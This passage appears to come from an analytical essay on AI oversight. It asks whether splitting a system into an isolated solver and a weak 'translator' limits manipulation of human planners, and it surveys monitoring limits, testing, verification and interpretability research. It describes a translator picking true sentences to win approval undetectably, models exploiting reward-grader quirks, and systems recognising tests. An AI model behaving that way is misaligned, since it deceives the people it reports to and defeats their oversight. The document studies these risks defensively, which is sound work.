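Translator A always reports the change in whichever measure the planners listed first in their request, which was journey time. Translator B starts with 20 true sentences and predicts how likely the planners are to approve the design after reading each one. It predicts 85% for the sentence about journey time and 40% for one about the market stop, so it sends the sentence about journey time. B's choice is at least a strong candidate for manipulation under the definitions above, because B chose the sentence to get approval and the planners would probably be upset to learn how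 B chose it.

No monitor of these runs can tell the translators apart. The request, the design, the sentence and the time of sending are the same, so the traces σ_A and σ_B are equal and p(σ_A) = p(σ_B) for every possible test p. The monitor must let both messages through or stop both, and stopping both withholds a true answer to the planners' main question. Even a perfect model of human psychology would not help the monitor, because the traces are identical. They would differ only if they included the networks' internal computations, and then someone would have to be able to interpret those.

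Other runs do reveal a difference. Suppose developers repeat the request word for word but tell the translator that the reader cares little about journey times and is terrified of overspending. Translator A sends the same sentence. Translator B now writes that the network costs 3% less than the budget. The developers could also tell the translator that this reader has no vote. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test of intent, which checks whether a system adapts its behavior to keep its influence over a person.

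These tests can flag honest translators and miss manipulative ones. A strict ban on letting the reader affect the report would count an honest translator as a violator if it used plainer words for a planner who doesn't know the jargon. Translator B would pass if the sentence about journey times happened to work best on every reader in the test. Developers could permit only changes that help the reader understand, but they would then have to define how that differs from manipulation, which was the original problem.

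### Rules that developers can enforce

Developers can instead restrict the translator's messages and what it knows when it writes them. Four such restrictions are practical, and each has a drawback.

| Rule | Manipulation it leaves possible | Usefulness it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template with numbers and set choices | Choosing the more flattering value where a field is vague, or exploiting what the template leaves out | The translator can't report a problem nobody foresaw, such as a long flight of stairs |
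| Limit on length | Picking the short message with the greatest effect | The planners lose reasons and caveats that they need to check the design |
| No adaptation to the individual reader | Exploiting weaknesses that most people share, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see | The translator can't explain things at the reader's level |
| The same report to everyone | Writing for the one planner whose vote will decide | Nobody can ask a follow-up question in private |

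The last two rules look alike, but developers would enforce them differently. A censor can enforce the rule that everyone gets the same report by comparing the copies, and the first copy that differs is a definite bad event. The ban on adapting the report to its reader concerns what the translator would have written to somebody else. Developers can enforce this ban by withholding the reader's identity, since the report can't depend on something the translator never receives. But the planners' request may reveal who they are, so a separate copy of the translator, which sees only the completed form and the design, would have to write the report.

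A length limit leaves fewer messages to choose from, but the translator's influence falls more slowly than the number of messages. Suppose each possible message would shift the chance of approval by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of 1,000 messages would raise the chance of approval by about 16 points and the best of 20 by about 9, so removing 98% of the messages would reduce the effect by less than half.

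Experiments give some idea of how much such rules would help. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side, while others read fixed, one-sided cards. In public policy and finance, the chats influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. In the health study, the cards strengthened people's existing beliefs more than one version of the chats did. The chats and cards differed in content as well as form, and the measures didn't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Still, fixed text probably reduces a system's influence in many cases without making the text neutral.

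The same experiments also count against a rule banning recognisable manipulative tactics. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the public policy chats, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. A censor that removed these appeals would make the translator's reports more pleasant to read but might not make them less influential.

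Evidence is mixed on whether adapting messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and one by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalisation had only small effects. In the Hackenburg study, including many facts was one of the main things that made a model persuasive. This is a problem for a length limit, because the facts that make a report influential are also what the planners want from it.

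### Stand-ins in ordinary security

A security engineer could reply that ordinary policies are imperfect stand-ins too. Schneider writes that policies expressed in the vocabulary of operating systems often have to be "approximations for what is desired". A military wants to keep its secrets from its enemies, but its kernels enforce a rule about which programs may read and write which files. Armed forces used such kernels even though the rule stopped Rushby's print spooler from deleting a harmless file and did nothing about covert channels.

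Ammann's traffic lights are another example. A separate hardware unit forces the lights into a safe flashing state if the gap between one direction's green and the next is shorter than 2.6 seconds. An engineer may decide a junction needs 6 seconds, but the unit would accept 5 because it applies the same minimum everywhere. The unit still catches the worst failures. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't reject a fixed template just because it doesn't capture everything people mean by manipulation.

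The reply justifies using these rules, but they still aren't as good as the rules for secrecy. A faulty traffic light doesn't search for unsafe intervals longer than 2.6 seconds, but a translator whose training rewards approval will tend to find the permitted messages that win the most. Military kernels also face clever opponents, but engineers can cap the leak in bits, as with the 80-bit form. Nobody has a similar cap for manipulation, and a single bit, whether to recommend a design or advise against it, may decide whether the city builds it.

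Many secrecy rules are also stricter than necessary, so obeying them guarantees the result people want, at least for the channels they cover. A length limit doesn't guarantee that the translator's report won't manipulate the planners. A template would guarantee this only if the translator had no choice about its contents, for example if the simulator filled in every field. The planners would then have to work out for themselves what the figures mean for the old quarter.

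## Auditing a neural network as the trusted component

Even with templates and length limits, the translator has some choice about what the planners read, so the planners still have to rely on it. People who rely on a kernel can pay an auditor to read its code, but if the translator is a neural network, it isn't obvious what an auditor would read.

### Lines of code and learned numbers

An auditor of seL4 reads 8,700 lines of C that programmers wrote for other people to understand. The auditor can compare each named function with the specification. At a careful pace of 150 lines an hour, one reading takes about 58 hours.

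GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters and is much too weak to serve as a translator. An auditor who read one parameter a second, nonstop, would finish in just under four years and still wouldn't know how the model answers a question.

A line of code usually does one identifiable thing, whereas a neural network parameter only scales or shifts some internal signal, and its effect depends on millions of others. This makes parameters harder to audit than their number alone would. GPT-2 small has 124 million of them, about 14,000 for every line of seL4, but clerks could check that many telephone directory entries one by one.

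Counting lines of code would understate how much has to be trusted in a neural network. The program that runs GPT-2 fits into a few hundred lines, far fewer than seL4 has. Engineers could probably prove that it does its arithmetic correctly, but the same proof would hold if someone had trained the model to lie.

The argument from flaw rates also doesn't apply to neural networks. A kernel with a tenth of the code has roughly a tenth of the flaws, but a language model with a tenth of the parameters usually makes more mistakes because it has learned less. Shrinking the translator helps an auditor only if some method of analysis works on small networks and fails on large ones.

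### A trusted base that fails some of the time

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that a language model makes a trusted base probabilistic and opaque. In an ordinary computer, a hardware setting called the no-execute bit marks part of memory as data, and the processor never runs anything stored there. Other defences can build on that rule because it has no exceptions. Training a model never to do something gives a weaker assurance, because the model complies with some probability that depends on its inputs and context, and nobody can prove that it always will.

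Randomness is the smaller of the two problems. Developers can make a model pick its most probable word every time, so the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer. But then a prompt that defeats the model once will probably defeat it again. Unlike a kernel, a network has no faulty line engineers can correct, and retraining it on the bad prompt may unpredictably change its answers to other prompts.

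The earlier estimate assumes random, independent attempts when it gives a 99% reliable check a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 attempts. But an attacker chooses each attempt based on the result of the last. Networks represent words as continuous quantities, so an attacker can change a prompt slightly, see whether the answer moves in the right direction, and continue from there.

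Suppose only one prompt in a billion defeats the translator. Random guessing would take about a billion attempts. If each attempt revealed which half of the remaining prompts to search, 30 would be enough, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Real attacks narrow the search less efficiently, but even a crude search can do far better than guessing. The attacker could also be a solver whose training rewards favorable reports.

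Running the check twice may not fix this, because a second check by the same network, or by one with similar training, may well miss the same things. Two checks that each miss 1% of harmful messages would both miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but data in a report on safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), gives reason to doubt that they are. One system for tracking pedestrians on video missed about 24% of their appearances in individual frames. If it had missed people at random, hardly anyone would have gone unnoticed for long, yet it lost track of 22% of the people for most of their time in view.

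### How much testing would be enough

Suppose the translator will handle 10,000 tasks, and the city accepts a 1% chance that it manipulates the planners in at least one of them. The failure rate per task can then be at most about one in a million.

If the true rate is *p*, the translator passes *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, developers need enough tests that a worse translator would have passed them all at most 5% of the time:

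(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million.

If a person needs five minutes to judge each test, judging them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work, compared with about 20 years for the whole proof of seL4. An automatic judge would be faster, but the audit would then depend on its accuracy, so it would become part of the trusted base.

The calculation also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists several: testers must draw the cases at random from an accurate picture of real use, the test environment must reproduce the real one, the judge must be right about every result, and the future must resemble the past.

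A translator makes all of these conditions hard to meet. The planners' requests change as the project goes on, and the translator may be able to tell a test from real use. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. The judge's task may be impossible, because an honest translator and a manipulative one can send the same true sentence.

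Bloomfield and Rushby also say that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Ten thousand flawless tests alone would therefore give the city roughly a 50% chance of 10,000 flawless tasks.

Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can still certify them because engineers also examine the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if that examination gives 95% confidence that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure justify expecting another 10*n* hours without one. A few aircraft can then enter service on modest evidence, and each year of operation without a failure helps justify the next.

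Developers of a neural network have no such head start, since nobody designed its inner workings. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand present machine learning systems well enough, and prefer to rely on simpler components that guard the network. They also call a failure rate of one in a million only "modest" assurance, and suggest that risks to humanity's existence might require one in a trillion. Demonstrating that rate would take three trillion tests by the same formula.

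Retraining adds to the testing burden because, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, tests support a claim only about the version of the software tested. Engineers who understand a program can sometimes argue that a small change leaves earlier results valid, but they have little basis for that argument when the program is an opaque network. If developers update the translator every month, they have to restart the three million tests each time.

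*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that gives guaranteed bounds on how often a model does something rare and harmful. The paper criticises earlier methods because their estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy. The new method could reduce the number of tests that developers need.

### What verifiers can prove about networks

A proof could cover every input in some range instead of a sample, but trying the inputs one by one is infeasible. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any method that treats the model as a black box has to try all of them in the worst case. A practical proof therefore needs a compact description of the inputs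 and a way to reason about the network's structure. The paper's method translates a language model into a simpler kind of machine that mathematicians know how to analyse, but it covers only single-layer models, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

Most verifiers start with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculate the lowest and highest value that each later unit could take. If the worst possible output is acceptable, the property holds for the whole range. But ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If two units both receive the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges must allow for anything from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Better tools keep track of the dependencies, and when that isn't enough they split the range into pieces and analyse each separately.

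Developers of these tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest contest. The networks ranged widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Sentences close in meaning to a known one get the same label |
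| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable advice over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is impressive, although the competitors had voted on which tasks to include. VGG-16 is larger than GPT-2 small, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why verifiers aren't used on language models. A typical VGG-16 task concerns slight changes to the pixels of one photograph and can be specified in a sentence, but nobody has a comparable specification for an honest report.

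The transformers in the third row have the same basic design as a language model. Their creators cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and the models label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the translator's work. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and another deals with requests for medical advice. But a much larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what happens after that step. If the larger model gives a dangerous question numbers similar to those of harmless ones, the verified classifier will give the wrong answer, so the larger model remains in the trusted computing base.

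Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, which seL4's developers can already provide. AI may speed up this work. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second with no wrong answers.

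The most ambitious result so far for a real language model is in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2 small turns each token into 768 numbers. The researchers asked whether small changes to all of these numbers at once could change the model's prediction of the next token. They certified that the original prediction would stay ahead of its 19 closest alternatives in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary in 20. Part of the calculation used sampling with a safety margin instead of a strict proof.

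The variation they allowed was only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest real token, so each certificate covers one actual prompt and infinitely many inputs that don't correspond to any text. Larger models are also much harder to analyse. In one test on the second layer, moving to a model about three times as large raised the time per case from 22 seconds to about 45 minutes, even though the researchers had halved the allowed variation.

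*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that developers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible, given how quickly the tools are improving. Developers might then prove, for example, that small changes in wording don't alter a translator's recommendation.

### Reading the mechanism

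Auditors could also try to work out how the translator reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by looking inside a network for parts that carry out recognisable steps. If they could trace a report to a step such as "predict which sentence the planners will approve", they could tell manipulation from honesty even when both produced the same report.

Researchers can currently trace only some of what a large model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced chains of internal steps in one of the company's models and found that it chose rhymes before writing the lines that led up to them. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured a small part of what the model was doing. An auditor who understood only a quarter of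 a kernel's operations would not certify it, particularly if those operations were the easiest to understand.

An explanation may also fail for slightly different inputs. To complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to detect that John appears twice and output "Mary". An earlier study had identified two attention heads, parts of the network that select which earlier words to use, as detecting the repetition. Zhang and colleagues examined both heads in 60 such sentences. With the input unchanged, one head behaved as described in all 60 and the other in 36. When tiny changes to the input were allowed, they could certify this behavior for the first head in all 60 sentences but for the second in only one.

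A missing certificate doesn't prove that the head misbehaves. But in that layer, the method generally certified nearly as many cases as survived the researchers' attacks, so most of the uncertified cases are probably real failures. The original finding was correct for the sentences as written, but an auditor needs to know what the translator will do with requests nobody has made yet.

Standard tools can give misleading results even on tiny networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,218 parameters, fewer than seL4 has lines of code, to recognise repetition. Removing either of the two attention heads they compared did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a common measure of importance rated one head about 50,000 times as influential as the other. Yet the network performed better on adversarial inputs when the lower-rated head was kept. Over 20 training runs, choosing which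 head to keep by their method gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for the common measure. The difference is modest, but the networks were very small.

### Searching for a planted aim

Interpretability can be useful without explaining everything about a model. An auditor may only need to find out whether the model has a particular kind of bad goal, and researchers can test whether auditors can do this by planting such a goal in a model and asking others to find it.

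Developers often train language models with an automatic grader that imitates human ratings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model 52 invented quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited quirks it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned the general aim of producing whatever graders score highly.

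Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the aim, using interpretability tools, trick prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This is the most encouraging evidence for auditing a translator, because the planted aim is so close to the feared one. The model wrote whatever graders would approve, and the fear is that a translator will do the same with the planners. Developers of a translator would also have the access that the successful teams had.

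However, by the same reasoning as in the testing calculation, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks, which the teams could find. No such documents would exist if a translator picked up its aim gradually from thousands of approved reports. Chocolate in an unsuitable recipe is also easier to notice than a true sentence that the translator chose for the wrong reason.

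### An easier test for the solver

The difficulty of auditing is also the best argument for isolation. Garrabrant described modeling people as "close" to manipulating them, mainly meaning that someone looking inside the system would struggle to tell the two apart. He therefore thought overseers might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but not honest modeling from manipulation.

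If one system does everything, it has to model people, so overseers must apply the hard test to the most powerful system they have. With isolation, any sign that the solver is modeling its reviewers is a violation, whatever the purpose. Only the translator still needs the hard test.

The easier test is also more practical because researchers can check whether it works. They can build pairs of solvers that differ in what they know, for example by giving one of them invented facts about fictional reviewers. They can check the hard test only on aims they have planted, which may differ from those that arise by accident. For the easier test, researchers can also use the evidence that social and physical reasoning rely on partly different neurons.

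However, nobody has a reliable version of even the easier test, and the boundary it has to draw is less clear than the one between physics and people. A transit solver has to predict passengers, so overseers would need to separate its reasoning about passengers from its reasoning about planners. A participant in Garrabrant's 2021 discussion with Shah raised the harder case of a system that reasons about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. Such a system might find ways to attack whoever is running it, even if it had no information that they were human. A transit solver could begin to reason about agents in general in the course of its normal work, by predicting how taxi companies would respond to a new bus route.

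Garrabrant agreed that general reasoning about agents is already worrying, though less so than modeling people. He didn't know whether a very capable system could do without it. Shah thought anyone who took this approach should probably forbid reasoning about agents too. That would make the rule safer, but the solver could no longer plan for competitors.

The value of isolation depends on how well the hard test works. Shah is more hopeful about the test, and suggested that overseers could look for a representation of deception inside the network or examine what the system would have done in other circumstances. If such methods work on powerful systems, developers can audit a single undivided system and have less need of a separate solver. If the methods work on no system, developers can't audit the translator either. Isolation helps an auditor most when the hard test works on a weak network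 but not on a powerful one. Present methods get harder to apply as networks grow, which favors isolation, but the networks they handle well are far too small to discuss a transit plan.

Splitting the system also creates a second component that can go wrong. Suppose any component has a 5% chance of becoming manipulative, and that the easy test catches 90% of solvers that have learned to manipulate their reviewers, while the hard test catches only 10% of manipulative systems. The chance that an undivided system is manipulative and escapes detection is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. With isolation, that chance is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, for the solver and 4.5% for the translator, for a total of about 5%.

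On these invented numbers, undetected manipulation becomes slightly more likely, but in nine cases out of ten it comes from the translator. The exchange is worthwhile if a manipulative translator is much less dangerous than a manipulative solver, or less likely to arise. Both possibilities depend on the translator being weak.

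## Whether a weaker translator is a safer one

The argument for a weak translator is that it can do less harm to people, is easier for auditors to check, and can still do the translating. Smaller networks are easier to inspect, although present methods work well only on networks far too small for this job. The claims about harm and ability are in tension, because a translator that understands people poorly may be bad at manipulating them but will also be bad at working out what they want.

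### Persuasion and model size

Most of the evidence on harm concerns persuasion, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain each talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

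The smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest probably had hundreds of times as many. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a model has to be made much weaker to become substantially less persuasive. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by 8.6 points, and halving that effect would require cutting the computing power used to train it roughly 500-fold.

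Post-training, which turns a raw model into a finished product, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Instructions mattered too. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

The researchers also made some models more persuasive by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among models with identical post-training, a gain of 3 points would otherwise have taken about 50 times as much computing power.

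However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing among the small model's replies. The result therefore shows that a small translator offers little protection if something stronger selects its messages, not that a small model can match a large one unaided. The solver could select messages indirectly if it learned which designs led to approval and chose designs for the reports they would produce. This is another reason for a censor to keep the planners' verdicts from the solver.

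Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote by itself. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then on a collection of arguments. The 835 American participants read texts on ten political questions. These texts were either neutral or written by one of four models and tailored to the reader.

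| Text | Average change in attitude, on the study's own scale |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on conspiracy websites and arguments | 0.178 |
| Small model trained on conspiracy websites only | 0.103 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Neutral text | 0.056 |

Dalmiere and colleagues didn't directly test the difference between the small persuader and GPT-4, but by their figures it is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The comparison is still weak, partly because GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, although earlier research had found it highly persuasive when it had personal information about the reader. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, and they found that training on examples of persuasion works, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from it.

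Small models trained to persuade have matched larger models without that training, though one had help from a large model and another faced a surprisingly poor opponent. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones still did better. This matters for the translator because training can cancel out the effect of size. Nobody would deliberately train a translator to persuade, but training it on the planners' approval would reward much the same behavior.

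Weakness may protect people so little because persuasion in these experiments depended more on the amount of information than on insight into the listener. In the 2025 study, each additional checkable claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. A translator with a crude human model could still win planners over by listing many facts that all favor one design.

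If so, limiting what the translator writes should work better than shrinking it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Restricting the models to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, reduced their effect by 4.2 points, and they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also reduced the number of checkable claims in a chat from about 37 to 12.

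That study included no small models. But at the 2025 rate of 1.6 points for each factor of ten, a model would have to shrink more than 400-fold to lose 4.2 points, which would also damage its understanding. Limiting length and speed leaves the understanding intact, but it isn't a complete answer, since the restricted models still moved people by almost 10 points.

City planners may be harder to persuade than these participants, who were strangers with no professional stake in the issue. In the 2026 study, the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points right after the chat to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would help little if the planners voted the same week.

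### What small models understand about people

A translator has to infer what planners want from what they say, and small models are noticeably worse at such inferences. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions based on 46 psychological tasks, where guessing would have scored 25%. Llama 2 models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

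Two other studies included newer small models. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combined 11,117 questions from nine existing tests of theory of mind. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) used 895 short stories to compare how well models answered questions about the stories with how well they could list what each character believed. The score for the lists reflects both missing and wrong beliefs.

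| Task | Small models | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from nine tests (Chung and colleagues) | SmolLM3 3B: 48.7%; Llama 3.1 8B: 57.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 70.9% |
| Questions about stories (Bawatneh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B: 60.8%; Qwen3 8B: 63.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 80.7% |
| Listing characters' beliefs (Bawatneh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B: 37.2; Qwen3 8B: 42.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 61.6 |

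The bottom row is the most relevant to a translator, because planners don't give it four possible meanings to choose from. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them. Some models answered every question about a story correctly and still credited a character with knowing about an event the character had missed.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured the effect of size more directly. They gave 41 open models stories in which somebody moves an object, either in front of another character or while that character is away. The models had to predict where the character thinks the object is. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 56.4%, the best reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage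 points.

This allows a rough comparison with persuasion. The best model scored 24.5 points above chance, so a tenfold cut in size would remove about a third of its advantage over guessing. A tenfold cut in computing power would remove less than a fifth of GPT-4o's 8.6-point persuasive effect. For the translator proposal to work, shrinking a model would have to reduce its power to persuade faster than its ability to understand people. The two scales are too different for an exact comparison, but nothing here suggests that this happens.

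A model's size also doesn't determine how weak it is. Tong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, from 2024, outscored older, much larger models. Developers who want a weak translator would have to define weakness by what the model can do, and test each replacement.

### Turning a vague request into a task

Small models can already do part of the translator's job. *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) describes earlier projects that trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to turn written descriptions into mathematical problems for a solver. But according to *NLData2Opt* (2026), such work usually assumes that the description and the data are complete. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says this approach suits people who can state their problem in nearly mathematical terms. A single translation gives people whose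 wishes are vague or still changing no way to discover what they want.

Real requests often leave out something important. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 203 cases in which junior researchers rephrased a question to an AI research agent after seeing its answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first lacked, often the scope of the question, the correct technical term or a preference about the answer.

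Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave them to three agents, one built on an 8-billion-parameter model and another on GPT-5.4. Omitting even one important detail made the answers significantly worse at meeting the original need. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they noticed, they often carried on without asking. They filled in the missing information with assumptions from their training. Their citations remained about as accurate as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

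A weak translator could make the same mistake with the transit network. Suppose developers have added the missing field for stairs to the task form, but the planners' request doesn't mention stairs. A translator that understood the planners well might consider heavy shopping bags and ask about stairs. A weak one enters the usual value, "no limit", and the old quarter still gets its station at the top of a long staircase, even though the planners can read in the report, correctly, that the trains will be frequent.

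The solver searches for the best network that the form allows, so it tends to find and use whatever the translator left open. An honest mistake on the form would often be harmless with a weak solver, but the translator's small misunderstandings matter more as the solver gets stronger.

Suppose a form captures what the planners want only if the translator gets five unstated details right, and its accuracy on each detail matches a model's accuracy on the questions about stories. A translator with Llama 3.1 8B's score of roughly 61% would get all five right about 8% of the time. One with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 81% would do so about 35% of the time, so even the stronger model would have to ask questions.

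Asking the right questions also requires understanding what people may have left out, which strong models don't do reliably. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked questions, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Developers could give a weak translator a fixed list of questions and have the planners approve the completed form, which is practical with only 20 fields. But the planners would have to realise that "no limit" on stairs could cut off the old quarter, which is the kind of connection they wanted the translator to make.

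### The confused deputy

A weak translator paired with a strong solver also raises an old security problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described how a privileged program damaged a file while acting for a user who had no right to touch it. The user didn't break into the program or change its code.

The program was a compiler, which turns code that people write into code that a machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in a file in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let the compiler overwrite the file because it had permission to write in that directory.

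Hardy argued that the compiler was a "confused deputy" because it acted with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. Programming it to refuse the names of sensitive files wouldn't have worked, because the list of such files kept changing and some requests to write in the directory were legitimate. Engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

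Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits a program to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging notes. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write there.

The translator is a deputy in this sense because it works for the planners but also handles the solver's output. Unlike the solver, it has information about the planners and can communicate with them. Suppose the solver may mark one figure in each design as the most important, and the translator's job is to explain that figure as clearly and convincingly as it can. If the solver's training rewards favorable reports, the solver can learn which figures to mark without learning why marking them works. It would then be using the translator's knowledge of people without having any of its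 own.

Making the deputy weaker wouldn't prevent this. A simpler compiler would also have overwritten the bills. Some evidence suggests that a strong model doesn't automatically dominate a weak one. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that larger models were more persuasive overall, but that this advantage disappeared in groups that mixed large and small models. However, those models weren't trained to win, and a solver that could try thousands of designs might be.

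Hardy's solution only partly applies here. Developers could let the planners, and never the solver, choose through their request which figures the report includes. Like a capability, this would tie the choice to the party entitled to make it. But an operating system can grant access one file at a time, whereas the translator's general knowledge of people is in its parameters and can influence every sentence it writes.

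### Reporting what it can't follow

The planners may also want to know why the solver chose a design, and a weak translator may be unable to follow the reasons and could be misled by them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports experiments in which models judged other models' answers. Weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning behind them. On a set of simple mathematics problems, the reasoning misled a weak judge in 3.0% of cases and a strong judge in 0.6%. Most of the answers were right, so there were few opportunities to mislead either judge.

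Strong models can be misled too. Jev, a model designed to choose among fixed answers, had the highest overall score in the tests by Chung and colleagues. They took 249 questions it had answered correctly and added a reason to each possible answer. When the reasons matched the answers, Jev was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% without reasons. When the researchers swapped the reason for the right answer with the reason for a wrong one, its accuracy fell to 25.3%. A translator that relies on the solver's explanations could be misled just as easily.

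A better solver may not give explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four leading models on how well their justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate models didn't do better on this measure. On simple mathematics problems, some of the leading models did much worse on it than the small ones when their answers were wrong. A stronger solver would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder for the translator to spot.

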